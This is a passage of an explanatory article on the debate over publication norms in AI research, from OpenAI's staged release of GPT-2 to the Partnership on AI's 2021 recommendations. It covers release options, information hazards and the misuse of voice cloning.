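# The debate on publication norms for AI research after GPT-2

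## GPT-2's staged release and the dispute over openness

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a research community about what to make public, when and to whom. In machine learning, the branch of computer science that produces most modern AI, the norm for years was to share nearly everything. The argument over whether that should change became public on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full version and asked the field to discuss how to handle research that people might misuse.

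Later in 2019, Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone set out a range of release options. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academics and civil society groups, worked until 2021 on recommendations for reviewing research. In 2022, researchers at Stanford called for a board to advise on access to models.

### What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI kept back

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. By repeatedly adding a word and predicting again, it could write a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It had much the same design as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, but with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The results were uneven but striking for the time. About half the samples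 on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model often did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learns in training, and the program combines them with its input to make a prediction. Researchers also call them parameters and use their count, about 1.5 billion in the full GPT-2, as a rough measure of size. Training is the expensive part. Anyone who has the finished weights can skip it, run the model on their own machines, and alter it with a little more training, or "fine-tuning". Once the weights are on the internet, the developer cannot retract them. A laboratory can publish a paper about a model without releasing the weights, but then anyone who wants to run the model themselves has to train it first.

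Machine learning researchers expected new work to be shared openly. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) wrote that early leaders of the field had deliberately created this norm so that others could evaluate and build on each advance. Google had followed it with its language model BERT only months before GPT-2, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited that release with a wave of further research. OpenAI had made a similar promise at its founding in 2015, when, according to Tech Policy Press, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code.

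In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, code for generating text, and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not expect to keep the technology secret, since other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have some time to discuss the implications.

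### Nine months, four sizes

OpenAI's February announcement contained no schedule, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May, with the second model. It means releasing weaker versions of a model, or releasing it to fewer people, before wider release, and using the time between to look for harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defined the method as running over a predetermined period, but GPT-2's release was less planned than that. As late as August, OpenAI was still leaving open whether it would release the largest model.

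OpenAI also corrected its parameter counts along the way, which is why accounts of GPT-2 disagree about the sizes.

| 2019 | Size first announced | Corrected size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Published the paper and the text-generating code |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Offered the two larger versions to partners; published sample outputs from all four sizes |
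| August | 762 million | 774 million | Published a report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | Released the full weights and a detector for GPT-2 text |

OpenAI combined the staged release with research partnerships, giving four groups early access to the larger models. Its August 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, covers both. A group at the University of Oregon looked for bias. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's text after the model had been fine-tuned. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

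The fourth group, at Cornell University, asked people how believable they found the output. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. (A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate a real disinformation operation, so the figure doesn't measure the model alone.) OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. By November the Cornell researchers had credibility scores for three sizes of the model. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. By that reasoning, however, a long enough series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the one before, can reach almost any level of risk.

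OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on. Even if a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and synthetic text, most of the posts it flags can be human-written when synthetic posts are rare. If one post in a hundred is synthetic, then out of 10,000 posts the detector will catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 495 that people wrote, so roughly five of every six flags will be false.

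When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It is hard to judge the staged release from this finding, because one would expect nine months without strong evidence of misuse whether the caution had worked or the model had never been dangerous. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the weights. But in 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3, the far stronger successor, private and let developers use the model over the internet, where it could respond to misuse.

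### The case against withholding

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, did not dispute that machine-written text carried risks. In 2015 he had trained a network to fake product reviews. But in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a February 2019 post that Zeus News reproduces, he argued that withholding a model makes sense only if the laboratory has something others lack. He thought OpenAI did not, because GPT-2 was "straight down the middle of the mainstream" of language research, and he would have expected a similar step within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had foreseen this and only wanted to buy time, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly.

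Within a day of the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a copy would take about $50,000 of rented computing for a month, perhaps twice that with trial and error. In August, before OpenAI had released its full-size model, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released a copy of it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the computing at about $50,000 and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

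Even so, the copy took six months to appear, and Howard had guessed at a couple. Difficulty does not explain the gap. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a model of the full size. Whatever time the policy gained came largely from other people's restraint, some of which may have been commercial. (Whether time gained this way reduces harm is a further question, which Ovadya and Whittlestone took up.)

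Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that the restriction hurt academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious users, who had the paper and plenty of other open work to start from, VentureBeat reported. A state or company that wants to run a disinformation campaign can pay for its own training run, but a student cannot. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, added that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from similar models, so withholding them slowed detection more than replication.

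Secrecy also makes it hard to check a claim. Hugh Zhang raised this concern in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He trusted OpenAI's results and worried more about the laboratories that would copy its secrecy. If "too dangerous to share" becomes an acceptable reason to withhold a model, anyone can claim a breakthrough that nobody else can test. OpenAI's sample outputs and partnerships partly addressed this concern, but researchers outside the partnerships still could not run the full model. Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong tool for technologies that work by deceiving people. Photo editing became much less misleading once everyone knew about it, and he expected the same of synthetic text. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

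Critics also objected to the publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and the headlines on the day of the announcement were about an AI too dangerous to make public. Anandkumar accused the laboratory of using danger as clickbait. The embargo itself proves little about motive, and even The Next Web, in an otherwise scathing piece, conceded that it was "par for the course". Lipton thought it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried, but he argued that a press campaign is a bad way to start a serious discussion of misuse. Crootof pointed out that, in general, a laboratory can overstate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposed that laboratories disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge their reasons.

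### The case for practicing early

Most of those who welcomed the decision did not claim that GPT-2 was very dangerous. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy had largely approved of the attempt to start building norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". They saw the low risk as an advantage. Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to Zhang in the same magazine, argues most directly that a field should work out its expectations on low-stakes examples, because it will be too late to begin when a hard case arrives. Zelikman did worry that GPT-2 could be used to fake grassroots opinion. Campaigners had already feigned public support with near-identical comments and been exposed by the similarity, but a language model could write each comment differently. Still, he expected someone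 to replicate GPT-2 within months, and he admitted that the corporations and governments with the most to gain could build their own models.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need past cases to learn from, and that where none exist "you have to generate" the evidence. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of something "very easily replicable", but thought that it might set a precedent and that people would come to see staged release as an option.

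Howard came closest to holding both views. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to warn the people who can fix it before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to do the opposite. But he also thought the public could defend itself only with the same tools the attackers had. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

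The two camps were partly answering different questions. Lipton and Anandkumar asked what withholding this model achieved, and on that question they had the stronger argument. Zelikman and Clark asked what the field would learn from doing so, and replicating the model could not refute their answer. The weakness in their case for a rehearsal is that if a laboratory sounds the alarm over a model that turns out to be harmless, people may pay less attention the next time. Clark, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic by 2024, returned to the decision that year in an essay quoted by Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared it to trading on a market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about the timing. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

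### The first imitators

Some developers changed what they released. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that wrote and detected fake news, and at first withheld its large versions, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Hugging Face limited its release of a conversational system and described how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that this was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This amounted to a weak norm, since the company matched what others had done and gave no separate estimate of the risk.

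The Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 by modifying the code for Grover, which had also been released in stages. Grover's code thus helped others get around OpenAI's staged release.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI's staff and others. Crootof rightly presents this as a decision to help build responsible norms, but Leahy gave up less than it seemed, because his copy was much weaker than the original. His *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On LAMBADA, a test that requires the model to follow a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. He still withheld it, because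 someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because releasing it would have undercut his argument.

His restraint depended on a conversation, and such conversations were hard to arrange. OpenAI admitted that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organization, or how to speak candidly about proprietary systems. Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but did not succeed.

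### A simulated review panel

In early March 2019, about three weeks after the announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner to try out a more orderly way of deciding what to publish. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical advance, complete with paper, code, training data and trained model. One group's advance generated video, another's found software vulnerabilities automatically, and others concerned conversation and reading comprehension.

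The panels first wanted an ordinary risk assessment, covering how likely and how serious the misuse would be, what resources it would take, and what benefits would be lost by delaying publication. If other laboratories were close to replicating the work, refusing to publish would gain a few months or years at most, so it made more sense to think about delay than about prevention. In considering how that time could be used, the panelists borrowed from computer security, where the finder of a bug gives the software's maker a fixed period to repair it. The comparison was imperfect because a bug usually has an owner who can fix it, while nobody can patch the effects of synthetic video. Many participants concluded that a review just before publication comes late, because it is easier to change a project at the design stage, or not to start it, than to finish the work and then try to keep it secret,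 especially when news may leak and force an early decision.

A short survey of 20 AI researchers afterwards found no agreement on whether such reviews should exist, though Leibowicz and colleagues noted that the sample was unscientific. One sizable group held that openness remained the best norm in almost all cases, another thought that review before publication could be appropriate and useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. The respondents did agree that if the field was going to restrict publication at all, it should adopt common standards rather than have each organization design its own process, as OpenAI had for GPT-2.

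## Ovadya and Whittlestone's range of release options

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, published in July 2019 between GPT-2's second and third releases, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) broke the decision to publish into several smaller ones. Aviv Ovadya had founded the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Jess Whittlestone worked at a University of Cambridge center that studies the future of intelligence. They wanted a shared vocabulary and a list of options long enough that people would stop arguing over "open" against "closed". They did not argue for any one policy on when or how to release research.

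Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote about synthetic media, which is audio, video, images or text that software generates or alters, and worried mainly about malicious use. Their most frequent example was voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular person's speech. It could preserve a speaker's own voice in translation, but scammers could also use it to impersonate someone in a phone call to their grandmother.

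### Three hazards

Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted the concept of an information hazard from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined it as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. They distinguished three kinds, according to what the research provides and who could use it.

- A product hazard is finished software that someone can use for harm as it stands, such as a free voice-cloning app. It helps people with little skill, or with motives so weak that they would not bother if it took any work.
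- A data hazard is detailed material such as code, training data or a trained model. It helps people who have some technical ability but no researchers of their own.
- An attention hazard is a pointer to a harmful idea, for instance that a cloned voice would make a phishing call more convincing. It helps people who had not thought of it.

An idea that has been public for years can still pose an attention hazard. Bostrom explains that anyone who wants to do damage has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and public worry about one of them shortens the search.

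Reducing one hazard can make another worse. Researchers can limit an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a harmful idea, by saying little to journalists about how criminals might use voice cloning. But until the public is worried, phone companies may not spend money on making caller numbers harder to fake, and platforms may not build detectors, which would leave people exposed to voice-cloning tools. Silence can also fail to limit the attention hazard, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

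The AI company Dessa ran into this conflict in May 2019, when it published a clip of the podcast host Joe Rogan saying things he had never said. Vice reported that Dessa withheld its models, source code and datasets, and wrote about the dangers instead. That kept the data hazard low, but the clip still showed everyone who heard it that such fakes were possible.

### The path to harm

Plenty of capabilities that could do harm never do much. Ovadya and Whittlestone described three stages between a research result and regular misuse.

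The first stage is awareness. Malicious people have to hear of the capability and believe that it will help them, and a scammer with a boss may have to convince the boss too. The second stage is deployment, which depends on whether they can find someone able to run the system, reproduce it from what is public, and get around any safeguards. It also depends on whether the tool fits into something they already do. The last stage is sustained use. People keep using a tool if it benefits them and they can tell that it does.

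By mid-2019 voice cloning had passed the first stage. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, a case that Shevlane and Dafoe later analyzed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Deployment was quickly getting easier. In June, a student at the University of Liège defended a master's thesis on the subject, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019). The public code of the same name implements a method from a 2018 paper and needs only a few seconds of someone's speech. Phone scams were an established business that could use fake voices without changing its methods, and in the United States a caller could easily make a relative's number appear on the screen. But Ovadya, in an essay for MIT Technology Review, thought the obstacles to sustained use were still too great for most malicious actors to be tempted.

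Ovadya and Whittlestone called movement along this path an "access ratchet" because it goes only one way. Once a technology is easy to use and has proved profitable for criminals, nobody can make it hard to use again. So we can't conclude much from the absence of misuse so far unless we also know how far along the path a capability is. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, partly because its developers didn't release the code. For more than a year, people needed technical skill to make good synthetic faces, but then websites appeared that produced them at a click. Anyone running fake accounts could use these faces instead of stealing photographs of real people, which a reverse image search can trace.

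Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a slower danger they call a "disinformation ratchet". A group could use synthetic media to win political power, then use that power to spread more disinformation and weaken its opposition. This harm is much harder to count than voice-cloning fraud, which is a reason not to treat fraud figures as a measure of the total harm.

### Content, timing and distribution

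The range of release options has three dimensions, and a laboratory can choose separately on each.

Content is what the laboratory releases. It might be a system that anyone can run, a system that people can also modify, source code, training data, a trained model, or only a paper. Papers can also differ in how much detail they give and whether they list harmful uses.

A laboratory can time a release in several ways. It can set a date in advance, or hold the work back and reassess the risk at intervals, say every two months. It can wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same thing. It can also release the work in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

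Distribution refers to who gets access. The widest option is release to the public, with or without a press campaign. Under "ask for access", the laboratory approves people case by case. Under "release safety levels", which resemble the risk grades biologists give to microbes, a person or organization would pass one audit and then see everything at that level. "Access communities" are groups of researchers who trust one another and share a repository informally.

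The package below is one illustration of how a laboratory with a good voice cloner in early June 2019 could have combined these options with the safeguards that Ovadya and Whittlestone listed for synthetic media, though they did not prescribe this combination.

| Choice | What it blocks | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper, but no code or trained model | Use by people who can run software but cannot rebuild it from a description | Replication by a capable student or company |
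| Offer cloning as an online service that makes the speaker read set phrases aloud | Cloning a stranger from a video found online | Faking the phrases with another cloning tool |
| Put a watermark in the audio | Deceiving anyone who checks for the mark | Deceiving a person on the telephone, who won't check |
| Share the model with vetted researchers who work on detection | General circulation, without shutting out defenders | A leak, or a mistake in vetting |
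| Reassess every two months, and at once if similar code appears | Secrecy that outlives its purpose | Harm in the weeks between reviews |

Companies were already doing some of this. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird required users to speak particular phrases, and the video company Synthesia worked only with clients it had vetted.

The package's weak point is that it would have needed revising within weeks, because Jemine's code would have triggered the last row. After that, withholding the laboratory's own model would have protected only its advantage in quality over the free one.

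### Voice cloning since 2019

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than $5 million in reported losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble and asks for money. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-assisted schemes in which someone poses as an executive or other official. Some of these schemes used cloned voices, but the report does not separate them from those that used only written text.

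Five million dollars is less than 1% of the $893 million that victims lost in all AI-related complaints, most of which was investment fraud. The figure is a minimum because it excludes victims who did not file a complaint or never realized the voice was synthetic. It also cannot show a trend, because this was the first year in which the FBI's report detailed AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Still, voice cloning has reached sustained use, as the FBI describes criminals extending the scam from grandchildren to other relatives and friends, which one would expect if the method makes money.

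Access has widened, as one would expect from the ratchet. The Decoder reported that Resemble AI has released a model that clones a voice from five seconds of audio, under a license that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. The model adds a watermark, but anyone with the full code can try to remove it.

The paid services were not much stricter. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Those four only had users tick a box confirming they had permission, NBC Miami reported. Resemble AI required a live recording, but testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective safeguard, which required the speaker to record a statement of consent, much as Lyrebird had done six years earlier.

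### The argument for restricting some releases

Ovadya and Whittlestone gave considerations on both sides and did not assemble them into a case. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument that a supporter of restriction would need:

1. Publishing some research makes malicious use easier.
2. Restricting publication slows malicious users down, even though others can replicate the work.
3. Defenders use the time gained to build protections.
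4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost in lost scrutiny and concentrated power.
5. Therefore the field should restrict the release of some research.

Whether publication makes misuse easier depends on who is reading. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, pointed out that it does little for a state whose own AI researchers could make the same discovery, and little for a petty criminal who can't follow a paper. It matters most to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The zone shifts with what is published. A new insight helps highly capable actors, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford the training. This is a good reason to decide separately whether to release the insight, the code and the weights, as the range of options allows.

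Predicting which research is dangerous is much harder. One difficulty is what Ovadya and Whittlestone called the composition problem, in which two harmless pieces of work combine into a harmful one. Voice cloning is an example. The 2018 method behind Jemine's code combined a program that reads text aloud with a technique from speaker verification, which checks whether people are who they say they are and would have looked to a reviewer like a security tool.

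Another difficulty is the slow drip problem, where a field advances so gradually that there is no obvious place to draw a line. When Dessa's clip came out, Axios (2019) noted that only the quality of the faked voice was new. Shevlane and Dafoe would have reviewers judge a whole line of research, including the models likely to follow, rather than the weaknesses of a single paper. That helps with gradual progress, but less with unexpected combinations, which are hard to forecast.

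The defector problem complicates the claim that restriction slows access. If some researchers agree to hold back and others don't, those who don't gain an advantage. In 2024, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explained a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but the company did not release the model widely. This kept criminals from using that model, though other systems were available to them.

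Ovadya responded to the objection that a technology "will get made anyway" by saying that how and when it is made still matter. Shevlane and Dafoe went further, telling researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for anyone designing a norm, but it can mislead a laboratory acting alone, because a rule that would work if everyone followed it may achieve nothing if only one group does. Others do sometimes follow, as Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2. The case for restraint is strongest where training is expensive and few groups could replicate the work, so it was weak for voice cloning, which a master's student could reproduce.

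The idea that defenders will use the time is borrowed from computer security, a field the guests at the Partnership on AI's dinner also drew on. Shevlane and Dafoe's main objection is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can fix the way a company fixes its software. The impersonation of the executive worked because people recognize one another by voice, which is a useful habit.

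Detection is the usual reply, but a detector for cloned voices would have to listen to private calls and would interrupt some genuine ones. In a 2020 paper for CSET, Hwang expected detection to keep crude deepfakes "largely at bay" and wanted the tools distributed widely. In *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (2021), Stray, Ovadya and colleagues warned that wide access could make detectors less effective by showing adversaries what to evade.

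This objection damages both sides. If there is no good defense to build, a delay gives defenders little to do. But publishing the research early doesn't help them either, so the critics of GPT-2's staged release lose their argument that openness protects people. What is left for restriction is plain postponement, with fewer victims in the meantime. Some defenses are technical, though, and in the hands of a few companies. Phone companies could make numbers harder to fake, and cloning services could insist on recorded consent. The Consumer Reports test suggests that such companies do not act merely because they have had time. (It is not a clean test of delay, since cloning tools were public throughout.)

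Shevlane and Dafoe help least with the last premise, that the benefits outweigh the costs. They tentatively concluded that publication helps attackers more than defenders in "a significant fraction of cases", but they deliberately left out the other benefits of open science. Those benefits are hard to separate from the danger because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone describe as the conflation problem, in which the goal of a research field may itself be usable as a weapon. For example, translators and swindlers both want a convincing copy of a person's voice, so researchers can't publish only the harmless part.

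Crootof gave the best reason for caution under uncertainty, which is that a laboratory can always release research later but can never take it back. She also saw that, without limits, this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything, including very beneficial work. It supports a delay with a review date more than it supports secrecy. She worried that laboratories would use safety as a pretext for withholding research, so she proposed making them state their reasons. She added that outsiders help define the norm when they publicly criticize weak excuses.

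The argument is therefore strongest when an expensive trained model is held back for a limited time and a specific person or group has a defense to prepare. It was weak for voice cloning by the summer of 2019, even though the fear of misuse turned out to be justified.

### Values and beliefs

People reject this argument for different reasons, some of which can be tested against evidence. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) begins with a contradiction in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI. One principle calls for restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another says AI research should remain open to everyone.

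Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the dispute was about facts, although someone who holds openness as a fundamental value may refuse any restriction, whatever the risk. They sorted the factual beliefs into three groups, all of which appeared in the GPT-2 debate: beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs. Anandkumar complained that withholding hurt poorly funded academics, which concerns risks because restriction creates risks of its own. Lipton believed that others would soon build the same model, which concerns the efficacy of withholding it. Zelikman wanted the field to practice before a hard case arrived, and the need for that depends on whether much more dangerous systems are coming.

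Questions of efficacy are the easiest to study, because one can measure how long a replication took or whether anyone built a defense while waiting. Questions about future needs require forecasts, and in 2019 informed people's forecasts differed widely. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, measurement could not settle how many grandparents would have to be defrauded to justify keeping a model from a student who wants to study it. Whittlestone and Ovadya accepted that such cases would remain and would need ethical argument.

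Ovadya and Whittlestone also observed that AI research had never been completely open. Few laboratories published systems that anyone could run, and many left out the code or data needed for replication, often for commercial reasons. A norm of restricting releases would partly replace choices that laboratories were already making without explanation.

### Expert evaluation and vetting

Machine learning researchers are seldom experts on fraud or propaganda, so Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended that outside experts, such as misinformation specialists, help map the risks of each kind of research and evaluate proposals when researchers ask. They suggested paying for these reviews so that the work would not fall on whoever wrote the paper. Like many of the Partnership's dinner guests, they saw an advantage in assessing risk at the start of a project. But much AI research produces general abilities,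 so a reviewer at that stage may have no particular use to assess.

Their other practical proposal was to build shared systems for vetting. A laboratory that gave out a model on request had to decide for itself whether each applicant was honest, often through what they called "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". A shared system could check each applicant once for all laboratories. They expected this to make some research more open, by giving organizations that had decided on their own to withhold results a safer way to share them.

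Vetting gives power to whoever does the checking, and a student without a well-known institution behind them could be rejected for no good reason. To address the fear of concentrated power, Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed legitimate, established procedures, so that a laboratory could not simply cite misuse and keep its advances to itself. The legitimacy of these procedures depends on who runs them. Crootof listed candidates ranging from the research team itself to an international organization, and thought the field might need several. Whittlestone and Ovadya called the question of who should run the procedures crucial, but left it to future work, as they did the question of who would pay.

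## The Partnership on AI's recommendations for reviewing research

Whittlestone and Ovadya had left open who should oversee decisions about publishing AI research. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper that followed two years of consultations, divided that responsibility among researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM created the Partnership in 2016, and Apple joined a year later, according to Enel's *Competitor collaboration before a crisis* (2020). By 2018 the members also included the BBC and the American Civil Liberties Union, Fortune (2018) reported. The Partnership could not tell its member laboratories what to publish.

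### Consultations and precedents

After a dinner in March 2019 where guests acted as a review panel, Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that the Partnership might produce a longer document on possible practices. In May 2020 it held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit research group. The institute's report that followed, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), made its most concrete proposal a risk score for papers. Each possible harm would have a weight for its seriousness. Reviewers would multiply each weight by a likelihood from 0 to 5 and add up the results. If the average score across reviewers exceeded a set limit, the journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts, or publish it under stricter conditions.

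The weak point is averaging the reviewers' scores, which can hide a danger that only one of them noticed. Suppose the limit is 20 points. One reviewer gives a paper 12 for spam and 10 for a rare but grave misuse, for a total of 22. A second reviewer also gives 12 for spam but doesn't think of the other misuse, so the total is 12. The average is 17 and the paper passes, even though the reviewer who noticed the grave misuse scored it above the limit.

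The institute also considered whether strict rules would create a "black market" in which rejected papers circulated without scrutiny. It thought this unlikely, because researchers need reputable publications for their careers. This is more true of researchers at universities than of those at company laboratories. OpenAI, for example, had announced GPT-2 on its own website.

The Partnership looked for precedents in other fields, including a dispute over research on how H5N1 bird flu could spread among mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse, recommended redacting parts of the work. It reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unknown whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

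Another study, the Partnership on AI's *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021), examined Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected virtually every modern computer. According to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat said that deciding whom to tell was one of the main difficulties. The Partnership on AI expected this to be harder in AI, where there is often no owner to notify and searching for people who could help may itself reveal the danger.

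In 2020 the Partnership also ran a workshop at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences. By then it had heard from researchers who thought the effects of their work were not their concern, and from others who felt responsible but did not know what to do. Rosie Campbell, who led the project, and her colleagues published the white paper on May 6, 2021, without waiting for agreement. Ovadya was among the main contributors.

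### Downstream consequences and the six recommendations

The white paper's central term is "downstream consequences", the ultimate effects of research on society, usually once someone applies it. The Partnership on AI distinguished these from research integrity, which concerns honest and replicable findings, and from research ethics, which concerns how researchers treat participants, workers and personal data. A team could report its results accurately, get consent from everyone in its training videos, and still build a tool that people use to make fake pornography. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, would usually miss this harm because they look at risks to the participants.

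| Audience | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose more in papers | State the contribution and its purpose, the possible consequences, and the computation used |
| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hold seminars and ask colleagues in other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Raise them while the project can still change |
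| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Make sure that candor does not cost them funding or standing |
| Conferences and journals | Add the subject to peer review | Judge how well authors discuss consequences, much as reviewers judge how well they discuss earlier work |
| Conferences and journals | Review risky papers separately | Have experts from several fields decide whether and how to publish |

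Nearly all of these recommendations are for people to say more. The Partnership thought the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible, so that others could find and study the harms. It reserved redaction and staged release, which it took from Ovadya and Whittlestone's range of options, for rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. Most researchers who followed the recommendations would release the same material as before, with a longer paper.

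### Three design choices

The Partnership wanted authors to reflect on risks in proportion to their paper's contribution. Every paper on facial recognition shares the risk that governments will use the technology for surveillance, and if every author has to describe that risk, the descriptions will soon be boilerplate. So researchers reporting a small advance could cite someone else's thorough discussion and write only about what their own work newly makes possible.

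When a paper reports the computation used, other researchers have the figure they need to repeat the work, and readers can roughly judge its environmental impact and who could build a similar system. Howard, for example, estimated that a copy of GPT-2 would take about $50,000 of computing, which a company could easily afford and a petty criminal probably couldn't. Such figures go out of date quickly because training keeps getting cheaper.

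The Partnership's last recommendation was to judge the quality of a paper's discussion of risks separately from the danger of the research. If reviewers treat the risks an author lists as grounds for rejection, authors have a reason to list fewer. The Partnership therefore wanted ordinary reviewers to reward thoroughness, and a separate group with different expertise to decide whether a paper was too risky to publish in full. That group was not to rely solely on the author's account. The two judgments can't be fully separated, since a reviewer may learn of a danger only because the author disclosed it.

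The consequences of research are easier to foresee when the work is close to an application. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the model's weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the errors. A better version could help train a cancer detector or a voice cloner, and the Partnership considered such work so far from any application that its possible consequences were too many to trace. Researchers presenting a face-swapping method, by contrast, can name a legitimate use, such as film effects, an obvious abuse, such as sexual deepfakes of people who never consented, and a possible remedy, such as a detector.

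The rule about proportion fits these examples less well than it seems to. A new gradient descent method that cut the cost of training by 90% would be a major contribution and so call for a long discussion, but its authors could say little except that more people could now afford to train models of every kind. A face-swapping paper might make only a small technical change, such as needing one photograph of the target instead of hundreds, yet expose anyone with a single picture online.

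The Partnership acknowledged that an incremental improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. It left such papers to the separate review, after which the method might be published but the code shared only with vetted researchers. But someone still has to flag the paper for that review, and a brief statement citing someone else's discussion makes that less likely.

### What happened at NeurIPS

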